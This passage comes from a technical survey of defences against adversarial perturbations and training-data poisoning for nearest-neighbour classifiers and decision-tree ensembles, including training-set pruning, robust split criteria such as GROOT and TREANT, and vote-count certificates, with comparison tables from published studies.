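Step 3 is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard in general but can be solved efficiently with two classes. Every link then joins a point of class A to a point of class B, so the graph is bipartite. A matching is a set of links that share no end points, so each of its links needs a separate deletion, and the total number of deletions must be at least the size of the largest matching. By König's theorem, this many deletions is always enough in a bipartite graph, and a program can use the largest matching to find which points to delete. In the line example, both links share the point at 0.3, so the largest matching has one link and one deletion is enough. For n points and m links, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a largest matching in time of order m√n.

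This argument fails with three classes. If one point from each class lies within 2r of the other two, a matching can use only one of the three links, but two points must be deleted to remove them all. Finding the smallest set of points to delete is then NP-hard. A simple approximation is to pick any remaining link, delete both of its ends, and repeat until no links remain. The chosen links share no ends, so even the best solution must delete at least one end of each, and the approximation deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. The remaining classes are still separated, but the extra deletions leave less training data.

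With more than two classes, the limit on what any classifier can achieve also becomes more complicated. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) computes it with a linear program that accounts for conflicts among groups of points. For example, if an attacker can move any two of three points from different classes to a common input, but not all three, a classifier that can randomise its labels can be right with probability one half on each point. If all three can reach the same input, the probabilities of the three labels there add up to at most 1, so the best average chance of being right falls to one third.

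Trying several values of r makes sense, and a program need not start again each time, as *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) points out for a closely related method. It can sort the pairs of oppositely labelled points once, from closest to farthest, and the links for any r are then the pairs at the start of the list.

### Protecting points with confident labels

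In 2018, Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but rejected it as unstable. For example, if 11 points of class A and 10 of class B all lie within 2r of each other, pruning deletes the 10 B points. With two more B points, it would delete the 11 A points instead, changing the label of the whole region.

Their robust 1-NN first selects points to protect from deletion. It gives each training point a confident label if a large enough majority of its neighbours agree, and no label otherwise. It then protects a point if its own label matches the confident labels of all the training points within 2r, itself included. (Their r is the full distance between classes, which is 2r here.) Finally, it deletes as few of the other points as possible to separate the classes by 2r, and applies 1-NN to the rest. With the settings in their experiments and 2,000 training points, a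 confident label required more than 95% of the 157 nearest points to agree.

If an input is within a distance τ of a protected point of its own class, every remaining point of the other class is more than 2r − τ away from the input. The half-gap certificate then gives a robustness radius of at least r − τ. With enough data, τ is small wherever inputs are common and η stays clearly above or clearly below one half throughout a wide enough neighbourhood.

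As the training set grows, robust 1-NN becomes robust where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by k-NN instead approaches the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy for perturbations of size r. In their sine example, the Bayes optimal classifier has a robust accuracy of zero for perturbations of size 0.1, so the guarantee for robust 1-NN applies to no points. Pruned k-NN still approaches a robust accuracy of at least one half as the training set grows.

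Their theorem requires only that k/n tends to zero, so one neighbour is enough. Without pruning, k has to grow to outvote stray labels, but pruning removes most of the stray labels that an attacker could have used. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary decision trees, and pruning doesn't make every local method robust. On a noisy version of the Half Moons data, the robust accuracy of pruned 1-NN approached 0.8 as the training set grew, while that of a pruned histogram classifier approached only 0.7.

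### Results on nine data sets

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on the same nine two-class data sets they used to test their attacks. They divided the average ℓ∞ robustness radius with each defence by the average for the same kind of classifier without a defence. A ratio above 1 means the defence helped. The second column shows the ratios for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set.

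| Data set | 1-NN, adversarial training | Robust 1-NN | 1-NN, pruned | 3-NN, pruned | Tree, pruned | Forest, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 2.37 | 1.04 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Covtype | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 3.31 | 4.51 | 2.13 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 v 6 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 1.75 | 2.57 | 1.77 |
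| Fashion-MNIST, 3 v 5 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.06 | 1.41 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 3.59 |
| Half Moons | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.92 | 2.58 | 1.82 |
| MNIST, 1 v 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.26 |

Pruning raised the measured radius in every case, by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69 for 1-NN. Robust 1-NN matched pruned 1-NN on four data sets, probably because protecting points changed nothing there, and did worse on the other five. The results for pruned 1-NN and pruned trees come from exact attacks, so a stronger attack can't change them. The 3-NN and forest results are less certain because they come from approximate attacks. For trees, robust splits were competitive with pruning, with a higher ratio on three of the nine data sets.

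The largest ratio, on the Diabetes data, is also the least impressive. Pruned 1-NN was 66.0% accurate there, exactly the same as a classifier that gave every test input the same label. The average radius includes only correctly classified inputs, so it does not penalise a defence for misclassifying a whole class. Robust accuracy is a better measure here because it counts misclassified inputs as failures.

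The next table shows the share of training points kept and the accuracy of 1-NN at each pruning strength. The results above use the middle strength.

| Data set | Accuracy, no pruning | Setting 0.1: kept, accuracy | Setting 0.3: kept, accuracy | Setting 0.5: kept, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 69.5% | 94%, 70.0% | 67%, 66.0% | 65%, 66.0% |
| Fourclass | 100% | 84%, 96.0% | 68%, 75.0% | 67%, one label only |
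| Half Moons | 92.0% | 85%, 91.5% | 57%, 84.0% | 50%, one label only |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 v 6 | 80.0% | 96%, 82.0% | 61%, 76.5% | 50%, one label only |
| MNIST, 1 v 7 | 97.5% | almost 100%, 97.5% | 86%, 96.5% | 52%, 81.0% |

Yang and colleagues call this setting r, but it seems to be the required distance between classes, which they define as 2r. All features run from 0 to 1, so if a setting of 0.5 meant a required distance of 2 × 0.5 = 1, pruning would have left essentially one class of digits. Yet pruned 1-NN still distinguished 1s from 7s with 81% accuracy at that setting. UCSD ML also gives the required distance as r in one place and 2r in another.

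If that reading is right, the middle setting defends against changes of up to 0.15. The Half Moons row then implies that no classifier can be both correct and robust to changes of that size on more than 57% of the training points. Always predicting the same label achieves 50%, so no defence could do much better than that.

### Adding adversarial examples instead

Adversarial training is a standard defence for neural networks, but it reduced the robustness radius on eight of the nine data sets for 1-NN and on eight for 3-NN. The line example suggests why. Before pruning, the boundary between the A point at 0.2 and the B point at 0.3 is at 0.25. Adversarial training moves a copy of each point just past this boundary and adds it to the training set with its original label, for example an A at 0.26 and a B at 0.24. The labels at 0.2, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.3 are then A, B, A, B, so 1-NN has boundaries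 at 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28, and the radius at 0.2 falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

1-NN memorises each added point and gives it its own cell, which is often close to points of the other class. A model that cannot fit every point separately may have to move its whole boundary. That could explain why adversarial training did better with trees, which Yang and colleagues limited to a depth of five. This training raised the average radius of single trees on six of the nine data sets.

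Wang and colleagues had already compared robust 1-NN with adversarially trained 1-NN. Robust 1-NN was more accurate under attack at every perturbation size on Half Moons and on data about the age of abalones. On MNIST, with only 2,000 images in 784 dimensions, it was slightly less accurate under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones. None of these attacks was exact, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the later one.

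### Where pruning fails

Pruning minimises the number of points deleted, regardless of their class. If 10 fraudulent payments lie among 990 legitimate ones, and each is within 2r of many of them, pruning deletes the fewest points by removing all 10. The resulting classifier labels every payment legitimate, so it is 99% accurate and no perturbation can change its prediction, but it detects no fraud. With two classes, one could give fraudulent payments a higher weight and still find the deletions with the lowest total weight exactly, by solving a minimum-cut problem. Checking how many points of each class remain is worthwhile with or without weights.

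Pruning also needs a distance that distinguishes near points from far ones. With yes-or-no features, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart under ℓ∞. If 2r is below 1, the only conflicts are between identical inputs with different labels, and if 2r is 1 or more, pruning leaves only one class. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest using principal component analysis (PCA) to replace such features with weighted sums of them. They also used PCA to reduce the images to 25 features, so their results do not show how well pruning protects against changes to individual pixels.

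Pruning may not remove any points from a dataset of full images. In MNIST, for example, different digits are already much farther apart than a perturbation size of 0.1 requires. 1-NN is weak there because the data is sparse, which deleting points cannot fix.

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) used the pruning algorithm to count conflicts in 13 data sets, with r set close to zero. Eight had none, but the algorithm had to remove 21% and 32% of the points in two others because many almost identical inputs had different labels. Better features or corrected labels would probably help more than pruning for those two.

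### A recent test

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compared both nearest-neighbour defences with three other methods on 569 breast tumours, using three features of the cell nuclei. They converted each feature to ranks between 0 and 1, then fitted every method to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 0.08. They averaged the test error over 17 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.08 and over 100 random splits of the data.

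| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| Neural network, PGD adversarial training | 6.79% |
| Neural network, TRADES adversarial training | 7.01% |
| Pruned k-NN | 8.92% |
| Robust 1-NN | 9.61% |

Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors than the others at every perturbation size, including zero, so part of their disadvantage is that they make more errors even without an attack. The result comes from one small data set, but it is stronger evidence against deleting points than against local prediction, since ALPHA, the new method of Zhang and colleagues, is also local. ALPHA divides the input space into cells, fits a simple curve to the labels in each, and chooses the cell size that gives the lowest error under attack on held-out points.

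Their theory explains why large cells help. Suppose there is one feature, and η, the probability of label 1 at a given input, changes at most in proportion to distance. Suppose also that label 1 is slightly more probable than label 0 in a strip of width h, and less probable on either side. Within the strip, η exceeds one half by at most about h, so ignoring the strip adds an error of order h². Keeping it creates two boundaries, and an attacker who can move each input by up to r can then change the prediction for a share of inputs of order r. Strips narrower than about √r are therefore not worth keeping. For r = 0.01, that width is about 0.1, ten times the size of the perturbation.

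## Choosing tree splits that withstand perturbation

One can also train a tree model to resist attacks as it grows, without deleting any training points. The first attempts added adversarial examples during boosting. Later methods change how the training algorithm scores each split.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted model for telling the digits 2 and 6 apart by attacking it before every round of boosting. For each training image, their greedy ℓ0 attack changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels to push the model's total as far as possible towards the wrong digit. That is too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. They fitted the next tree to the original and altered images together, all with their correct labels, then discarded the altered images and made new ones. In 1,000 rounds they trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more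 than 24,000 images at once. The trees had to be six levels deep instead of four to keep the error low.

This helped under ℓ0 but made the model easier to fool under the other three norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees are the cause. Boosting never changes a tree after fitting it, so an adversarial example made in round 500 can influence only the trees fitted from that round onwards. The earlier trees keep their weaknesses and still count towards the total. In a neural network, by contrast, each new adversarial example can change every weight.

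The choice of norm probably matters more. An ℓ0 attacker can cross a threshold wherever it lies, so training on ℓ0 examples pushes the model to rely on more pixels but does not push its thresholds away from common pixel values. Andriushchenko and Hein repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ examples. For the digits 2 and 6, with changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) fell from 89.6% to 15.1%. It also fell on six of the seven other data sets they tried. Adversarial boosting can therefore work when the examples match the attack, although methods that build robustness into the splits usually do better.

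### Scoring a split after the worst move

Chen and colleagues train every tree to be robust, starting with the first. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to ε. The attacker can then move a training point across a split's threshold only if the point is within ε of it. The robust split is the one with the best score after the attacker has moved these points to make that score as bad as possible. Under ℓ∞, calculating this score involves only the feature being tested, since changes to other features cannot move a point across the threshold.

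In the ten-point example from the first section, every point is within the attacker's reach of the horizontal split and none is within reach of the vertical one. Suppose five points have each label. The horizontal split puts one point of each label on the wrong side. The vertical split puts 3 points of the first label and 1 of the second on one side, and 2 and 4 on the other. Without an attack, the reduction in Gini impurity is 0.18 for the horizontal split and 0.08 for the vertical one. But the attacker can push all ten points to the same side of the horizontal threshold, which reduces that split's gain to zero. The vertical split's gain stays at 0.08, so it is the better choice under attack.

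Finding the worst moves is the difficult part, because m points within reach of the threshold can be divided between the two sides in 2^m ways. Gini impurity depends only on the number of points of each class on each side, and the attacker does the most damage by putting the same fraction of each class on the left. Suppose a node holds ten legitimate and ten fraudulent payments, and a threshold sends six legitimate payments and one fraudulent one to the left and the rest to the right. The only payments within ε of the threshold are seven of the nine fraudulent ones on the right.

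| Attacker's move | Left: legitimate, fraudulent | Right: legitimate, fraudulent | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 1 | 4, 9 | 0.363 |
| All seven to the left | 6, 8 | 4, 2 | 0.476 |
| Five to the left | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |

The impurity before splitting is 0.500, so the third move makes the split worthless. Moving all seven payments would overshoot.

For single trees, Chen and colleagues search through the possible counts at every threshold, so the fitting time can grow with the square of the number of points. That is too slow for boosting on large data sets, so their boosted version tries only four cases: no point moves, all the points within reach go left, they all go right, or they all swap sides. This takes constant time per threshold but can miss the worst attack. In the payment example, the seven payments all start on the right, so the four cases give only the first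 two rows of the table. The shortcut would put the worst impurity at 0.476 and show a small gain that the split doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues added the shortcut to XGBoost and compared the robust models with ordinary ones. They could use Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on five of their data sets. Features range from 0 to 1, and the radii are averaged over correctly classified test inputs.

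| Data set | ε in training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | ℓ∞ radius, ordinary | ℓ∞ radius, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 v 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

On the MNIST digits, the average radius became almost five times as large, while accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The robust trees were six levels deep and the ordinary ones four. MNIST is an unusually easy case because more than 80% of its pixels are completely black or white, so moving a threshold from just above black to mid-grey misplaces few points. On Cod-RNA, the robust model was 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one, and its average radius was only about a quarter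 of the ε used in training.

The results also support the explanation about early trees. On all ten MNIST digits, an attack needed an average change of 0.330 to fool the first 20 robust trees, compared with 0.033 for the first 20 ordinary ones. Making the ordinary trees shallower did not give the same benefit as choosing robust splits.

### When the attacker changes plans

The robust score assumes that the attacker makes the worst move at the current split. A real attacker sees the finished tree, and later splits can make a different move more damaging. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with seven points whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the first three points left and the others right, but the attacker can push the point with value 0 to the right. The loss is the sum of squared errors after the worst attack.

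| Tree | Leaf values, left to right | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1, 2 | 5.00 |
| Same split, leaf values chosen for the attack | −1.5, 1.6 | 3.70 |
| Right leaf split again | −1.5, 1, 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, with a constraint | −1.5, 1.5, 2 | 3.00 |

Without an attack, the ordinary split has a loss of 2. Choosing the leaf values to account for the attack limits the loss under attack. The next split then gives the point with value 0 a leaf with value 1, where its squared error is 1. The attacker prefers to leave the point on the left, where its error is 2.25, so a split that was meant to improve the tree makes it slightly worse. TREANT prevents this by constraining the new leaf values so that the attacker gains nothing by switching, a property Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance.

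TREANT also differs from the four-case shortcut by counting each point within reach at the larger of its losses in the two leaves and adjusting both leaf values to minimise the total. With the usual loss functions this is a convex problem, so a numerical solver can find the minimum without listing every way to divide those points between the leaves.

TREANT allows the attacker to have different limits on different features. It accepts a total budget and rules such as "a reported income below 30,000 can rise by up to 2,000, using 1 unit of the budget". However, the fitting time can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

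On three public data sets, Calzavara and colleagues improved the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks one class above the other, by roughly 10% to 20% against the strongest attacker. They also found that the robust trees of Chen and colleagues were easier to fool than adversarial boosting. Andriushchenko and Hein found that the robust trees were harder to fool under ℓ∞ on six of eight data sets. The two studies used attackers with different powers, so both findings may be right, and neither ranking necessarily holds for other kinds of attack.

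### A formula for the worst case

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the search for the worst counts with a formula. Their algorithm is called GROOT. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of legitimate payments on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the numbers of fraudulent payments that cannot cross, and I₁ the number that can. If only the fraudulent payments move, the attacker should place

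x = L₀(L₁ + R₁ + I₁)/(L₀ + R₀) − L₁

of the movable ones on the left. GROOT rounds x to a whole number and keeps it between 0 and I₁. In the payment example, x = 6 × 10/10 − 1 = 5, which agrees with the table. If both classes can move, many combinations are equally bad, and GROOT takes the one closest to the current positions.

The formula takes the same time however many points are within reach, so fitting time grows as n log n for n points, as it does for an ordinary tree. GROOT also tries more thresholds. If a point is at 3.3 and can move by 0.2, it considers splits at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the set of points within reach changes there. After choosing a split, it sends the moved points to the side where the attacker put them and continues growing the tree.

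Vos and Verwer compared trees of depth four on 14 data sets, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The average robust accuracy was 55.9% for ordinary trees, 74.9% for the four-case method, 76.6% for TREANT and 76.9% for GROOT. GROOT lacks TREANT's attack invariance but was about a hundred times faster. Attack invariance seems to add little protection on average for data sets of this kind.

The averages combine very different results. On data about spam emails, GROOT raised robust accuracy from 34.0% to 87.4%. On data about blood donors, ordinary trees, GROOT and the four-case method all scored 76.9%. Vos and Verwer thought some features in the blood-donor data separated the classes widely enough for ordinary trees to be robust. Their later paper, *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggests instead that the data limit every method. Using the matching method described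 under pruning, it finds that no classifier can have higher robust accuracy on these data than a constant prediction, so the tie is not evidence about the methods.

### Optimal robust trees

All these methods are greedy and can fail on the XOR pattern, where no first split is useful by itself. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees* instead searches for the whole tree at once. Fitting a robust model normally requires a new search for the worst attack on every candidate model. This search is unnecessary for a tree fitted to minimise the number of errors, because an attack can make the tree misclassify a training point exactly when it can move the point into a leaf with the wrong label.

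This condition can be encoded in a mixed-integer linear program. Some variables set the feature and threshold at each node, and others record whether each training point can go left, right or both ways. If a point can go both ways, the program follows both branches. Another variable for each point equals 1 if any path the point can take ends at a leaf with the wrong label, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. On an XOR pattern with ε = 0.1, the method finds the right tree, while GROOT and TREANT find no useful split.

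The method had much less of an advantage on real data. The paper compares six versions of it with GROOT and TREANT on eight data sets, at three perturbation sizes each, with 30 minutes for each fit. Average robust accuracy on test data ranged from 69.2% to 73.5% across the eight methods. The best-scoring version started the solver with GROOT's tree and searched for improvements. Where a solver could prove which tree was best on the training data, GROOT's robust accuracy was usually within 5% of that tree's, and at worst about 87% of it.

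Most of those proofs stopped at depth two, and a few reached depth four. The method suits data sets of up to a few thousand points and tens of features. For larger data sets, GROOT alone is the sensible choice.

### Boosting against an attack on the whole ensemble

An attacker can weaken many trees in a boosted model with a single change to the input. Chen and colleagues score each new split under the worst perturbation at its threshold, but they take the earlier trees' output at the original input. Andriushchenko and Hein also account for the attack's effect on the earlier trees. For each training point, they use their certificate to compute the worst-case total output of those trees, then fit the next tree to reduce the loss based on these totals.

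Suppose the current trees' outputs sum to 2 in favour of a point's true label, but an attacker might reduce this sum to −1. With the exponential loss, ordinary boosting gives the point a weight of only e⁻² ≈ 0.14 when fitting the next tree, because the current trees already classify it correctly. The robust version gives it a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, about twenty times as much.

The loss calculated this way is an upper bound on the real loss under attack, so lowering it also limits the real loss. For a given threshold, the bound is a convex function of the two leaf values, so the program can find the best values. A later split can raise the bound again, so the program prunes each finished tree until adding it is certain to lower the bound. For stumps, the program can minimise the exact loss under ℓ∞ attack instead of the bound. In the worst case, fitting time grows with the square of the number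 of training points.

The next table gives exact robust errors for boosted trees of depth four on five of the eight two-class data sets. The task in the last row is to tell two German traffic signs apart.

| Data set and ε | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 81.0% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Cod-RNA, 0.025 | 37.6% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
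| Diabetes, 0.05 | 55.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| MNIST 2 v 6, 0.3 | 89.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Traffic signs, 8/255 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 4.7% |

Their method had the lowest robust error on all eight data sets. On the traffic signs, both other defences did worse than no defence. For their own models, the certificate's bound was within half a percentage point of the exact robust error on every data set, but for the ordinary model on the digits, the bound was 100% when the exact figure was 89.6%.

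Andriushchenko and Hein handled ten-class datasets by fitting one model per class against all the others. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they proved a robust error of at most 12.5%, with an ordinary error of 2.7%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the robust error was at most 74.7%, but the ordinary error was 58.5%, so most of the errors occur without any perturbation. Trees that test individual pixels are poor at recognising photographs. The best provably robust convolutional network in their comparison had proven robust errors of 8.1% on MNIST and 68.0% on CIFAR-10.

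### The cost of fitting and checking

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on six data sets and tuned each for both accuracy and robust accuracy. They also tuned the ε used in training instead of setting it equal to the perturbation size in the test. The table gives medians for two of the data sets. TREANT ran out of time on the larger one.

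| Method | Card fraud: accuracy, robust accuracy | Training time | Ionosphere: accuracy, robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77%, 10% | 0.3 s | 92%, 83% | 0.2 s |
| Ordinary boosting | 76%, 3% | 2.2 s | 85%, 80% | 0.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 77%, 76% | 2.5 s | 94%, 92% | 0.5 s |
| Forest with four-case splits | 76%, 73% | 2.2 s | 94%, 88% | 0.3 s |
| Boosting with four-case splits | 74%, 41% | 3.1 s | 91%, 80% | 0.3 s |
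| Provably robust boosting | 78%, 78% | 2,823 s | 92%, 90% | 36 s |
| TREANT forest | – | – | 91%, 88% | 2,905 s |

GROOT forests are the best starting point on this evidence. They came within two percentage points of provably robust boosting on both data sets, in a small fraction of the training time. Chen and colleagues had reported large gains from boosting with four-case splits, but it performed weakly here, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why.

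Tuning for robustness requires measuring the robust accuracy of every candidate model, which adds to the training time. With an exact solver, GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train, while checking provably robust boosting models took about a tenth of their training time. Checking time grew steeply with both the depth and the number of trees, so small ensembles are worth trying first.

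Tuning an ordinary forest for robust accuracy may also be enough. On the German credit data, a forest tuned this way had a robust accuracy of 70%, against 69% for GROOT and 72% for provably robust boosting. As with pruning, the errors for each class need checking, because Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their boosted models gained robustness on the fraud data by favouring the more common label.

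### Setting ε for each feature

A single ε for all features makes methods easy to compare but rarely describes a real attacker. GROOT accepts a separate limit for each feature and direction. Suppose payments range from 0 to 2,000 and a fraudster is willing to reduce a payment by up to 100. After payments are scaled to the range 0 to 1, the limit is 0.05 downwards and zero upwards. The fraudster might also be able to raise the number of past purchases but not lower it, and might have no control over the age of the account. A feature with a limit of zero in both directions keeps its ordinary thresholds, so the model can use it without loss of accuracy.

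Yes-or-no features need a different approach, based on whether an attacker can change the answer at all. If the values are 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, an ε of 0.4 offers no protection because no point can cross the threshold, while an ε of 0.6 lets every point cross and makes the feature useless.

Honest customers do not try to make their payments look fraudulent, so GROOT has a setting that can let only the fraudulent points move. Another setting gives the share of fraudulent points that attackers will try to move. Both settings reduce the accuracy lost by preparing for attacks that will not happen.

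When nobody knows what attackers can do, the matching bound on robust accuracy helps narrow the choice of ε. If the bound is still 100%, the attack may be too weak to show differences between methods. If it has fallen to the share of the most common class, no model can do better than always predicting that class. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees* therefore tests three values of ε, at which the bound is a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between these extremes.

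Gerlach and colleagues instead look for the ε at which attacks flip about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. They found 0.06 for the German credit data and only 0.00015 for the card fraud data, so copying an ε from another data set is unwise. But the method is unstable. On the fraud data, the forest in their later comparison lost 87% of its correct predictions at the chosen ε, instead of about 10%. Repeating the search with several forests would show how reliable the chosen ε is.

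### Recognising a wrong ε or norm

Setting ε too large lowers accuracy without achieving the intended radius. Chen and colleagues' Cod-RNA model is a likely example, with an ε of 0.2 and an average radius of 0.054. At an ε of 0.025, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees lost only 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the same data. Part of that improvement comes from their method, since Chen and colleagues' trees still lost nearly seven points at that ε.

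If ε is too small, the robust model will be almost the same as the ordinary one. A histogram of the thresholds is a quick way to check for this, because it doesn't require running any attacks. For the digits 2 and 6, with ε = 0.3, nearly all the thresholds in Andriushchenko and Hein's robust model were between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a fully black or white pixel by up to ε would not cross them. The ordinary and adversarially boosted models had many thresholds close to 0 or 1. If the thresholds barely move after robust training, ε may not be in the same units as the scaled features.

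One can detect that a model was trained for the wrong norm only by measuring its radius under other norms too, as with adversarial boosting. Robust splits carried over to other norms better. On the digits, training for ℓ∞ also raised the average ℓ1 radius from 0.72 to 1.84 and the average ℓ2 radius from 0.18 to 0.78. There is no reason to expect the same under ℓ0, where moving a threshold further from the data offers no protection.

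## Guarding against corrupted training data

The defences described so far work only if the training data are genuine. A fraudster who opens a few accounts and makes small payments that nobody reports can get those payments stored as legitimate, and later frauds may then look legitimate too. In the eight-point data set, adding E alone puts a wedge of label 1 into the 1-NN map. The natural measure of resistance to poisoning is the number of training points an attacker must add, delete or alter to change a prediction. A safe number of changes, meaning one too small to change the prediction, follows directly from the vote for k-NN but is much harder to find for trees.

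### Counting votes

Each added, deleted or altered training point changes at most one of the k votes. A point added close to the input pushes out the farthest of the k neighbours. Deleting a neighbour lets in the next closest point. Altering a point can, at worst, replace a vote for the leading label with a vote for the other one. In a two-class vote of a to b, each change cuts the lead by at most 2, so flipping the result takes at least (a − b)/2 changes.

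Suppose k = 25 and the neighbours vote 18 to 7 for "legitimate". After five changes, "legitimate" still wins by at least 13 to 12, but a sixth could make it lose 12 to 13. An attacker who can relabel the neighbours needs exactly six changes, but one who can only add points may need more, because some of the neighbours they displace may already have voted "fraud".

The same count applies if the poisoning has already happened, and the user doesn't need to know which points are corrupted. If at most five of the stored points are corrupted, the genuine data differ from the stored data by at most five changes and would have given the same label.

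Few other classifiers allow such a simple calculation. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the smallest number of label changes that can alter a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. According to *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), computing an optimal attack on k-NN is also NP-hard, probably because each added point can affect many inputs at once. The vote certificate avoids this difficulty by treating one input at a time.

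### Certified accuracy on images

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies the vote certificate to k-NN and to radius neighbours, a rule that takes a vote among all training points within a fixed distance of the input. The paper measures certified accuracy, a lower bound on test accuracy that holds no matter how an attacker poisons a given number of training points.

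When an attacker could poison 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, radius neighbours had a certified accuracy 22.9 percentage points higher than a defence based on bagging and 40.8 points higher than partitioned training, which fits separate classifiers to separate parts of the data. Jia and colleagues had set all the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. All three methods take votes, but altering one training point can change several votes in bagging and partitioned training.

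These certificates need very large neighbourhoods. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 for k-NN, so even a unanimous vote tolerates only 2,499 changes. A smaller k gave better accuracy without an attack, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned points grew. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody found a similar benefit from a large k on MNIST, where k-NN stayed about 80% accurate when an attacker could replace 100 training points.

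Part of the advantage of radius neighbours comes from certifying several inputs together. Suppose two inputs have different predicted labels, each leads its runner-up by 8 votes to 3, and an attacker can alter three training points. That is enough to flip either prediction alone. The attacker can move three points close to the input to vote for the runner-up, which raises it to 6 votes, but must also take at least two votes away from the leader. The three moved points might count against both inputs, but each point taken away can have voted for only one of the two leading labels. Flipping both predictions would therefore require taking away at least four points, and the attacker can alter only three. At least one prediction survives, although the certificate doesn't identify which. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned points, certifying inputs together raised certified accuracy by 15.1 percentage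 points. The argument fails for k-NN because an added point also pushes out an old neighbour.

### What the vote count leaves out

The vote count assumes that poisoning leaves the distances between the genuine points unchanged. Jia and colleagues met this condition by describing each image with histograms of oriented gradients, a fixed formula that summarises the directions of edges. They also tried features from CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. With 500 poisoned training images, CLIP's features raised the certified accuracy of k-NN on CIFAR-10 by 43 percentage points. But this result assumes that nobody had poisoned CLIP's own training data, which the certificate does not cover.

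Ordinary standardising also breaks the condition. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of about 1 across 10,000 points. Adding one point with a value of one million raises the standard deviation to about 10,000, so standardising shrinks the differences between the original points along that feature by a factor of about 10,000. The feature then hardly affects the distances, so a single bad point may change the neighbours of every input. It is safer to set the scale from trusted data or to limit extreme values before standardising.

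Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that when k is chosen by cross-validation, poisoned points far from an input can also change the selected k, and with it the label. One way to rule this out is to check whether every candidate k gives the same label with a large enough lead, in which case the choice of k does not matter. When this check fails, Li and colleagues search for a set of points whose removal, followed by a new choice of k, changes the prediction.

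| Data set | Training points | Points the attacker may have added | Predictions proved stable | Predictions shown to be unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| Human activity | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% |

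A prediction is unstable if removing some set of points of the allowed size would change it, so an unstable prediction can still be correct. The Letter data look especially weak, probably because they have 26 classes with only about 730 training points each. Removing 190 points could take away a quarter of one class.

### Records that contradict each other

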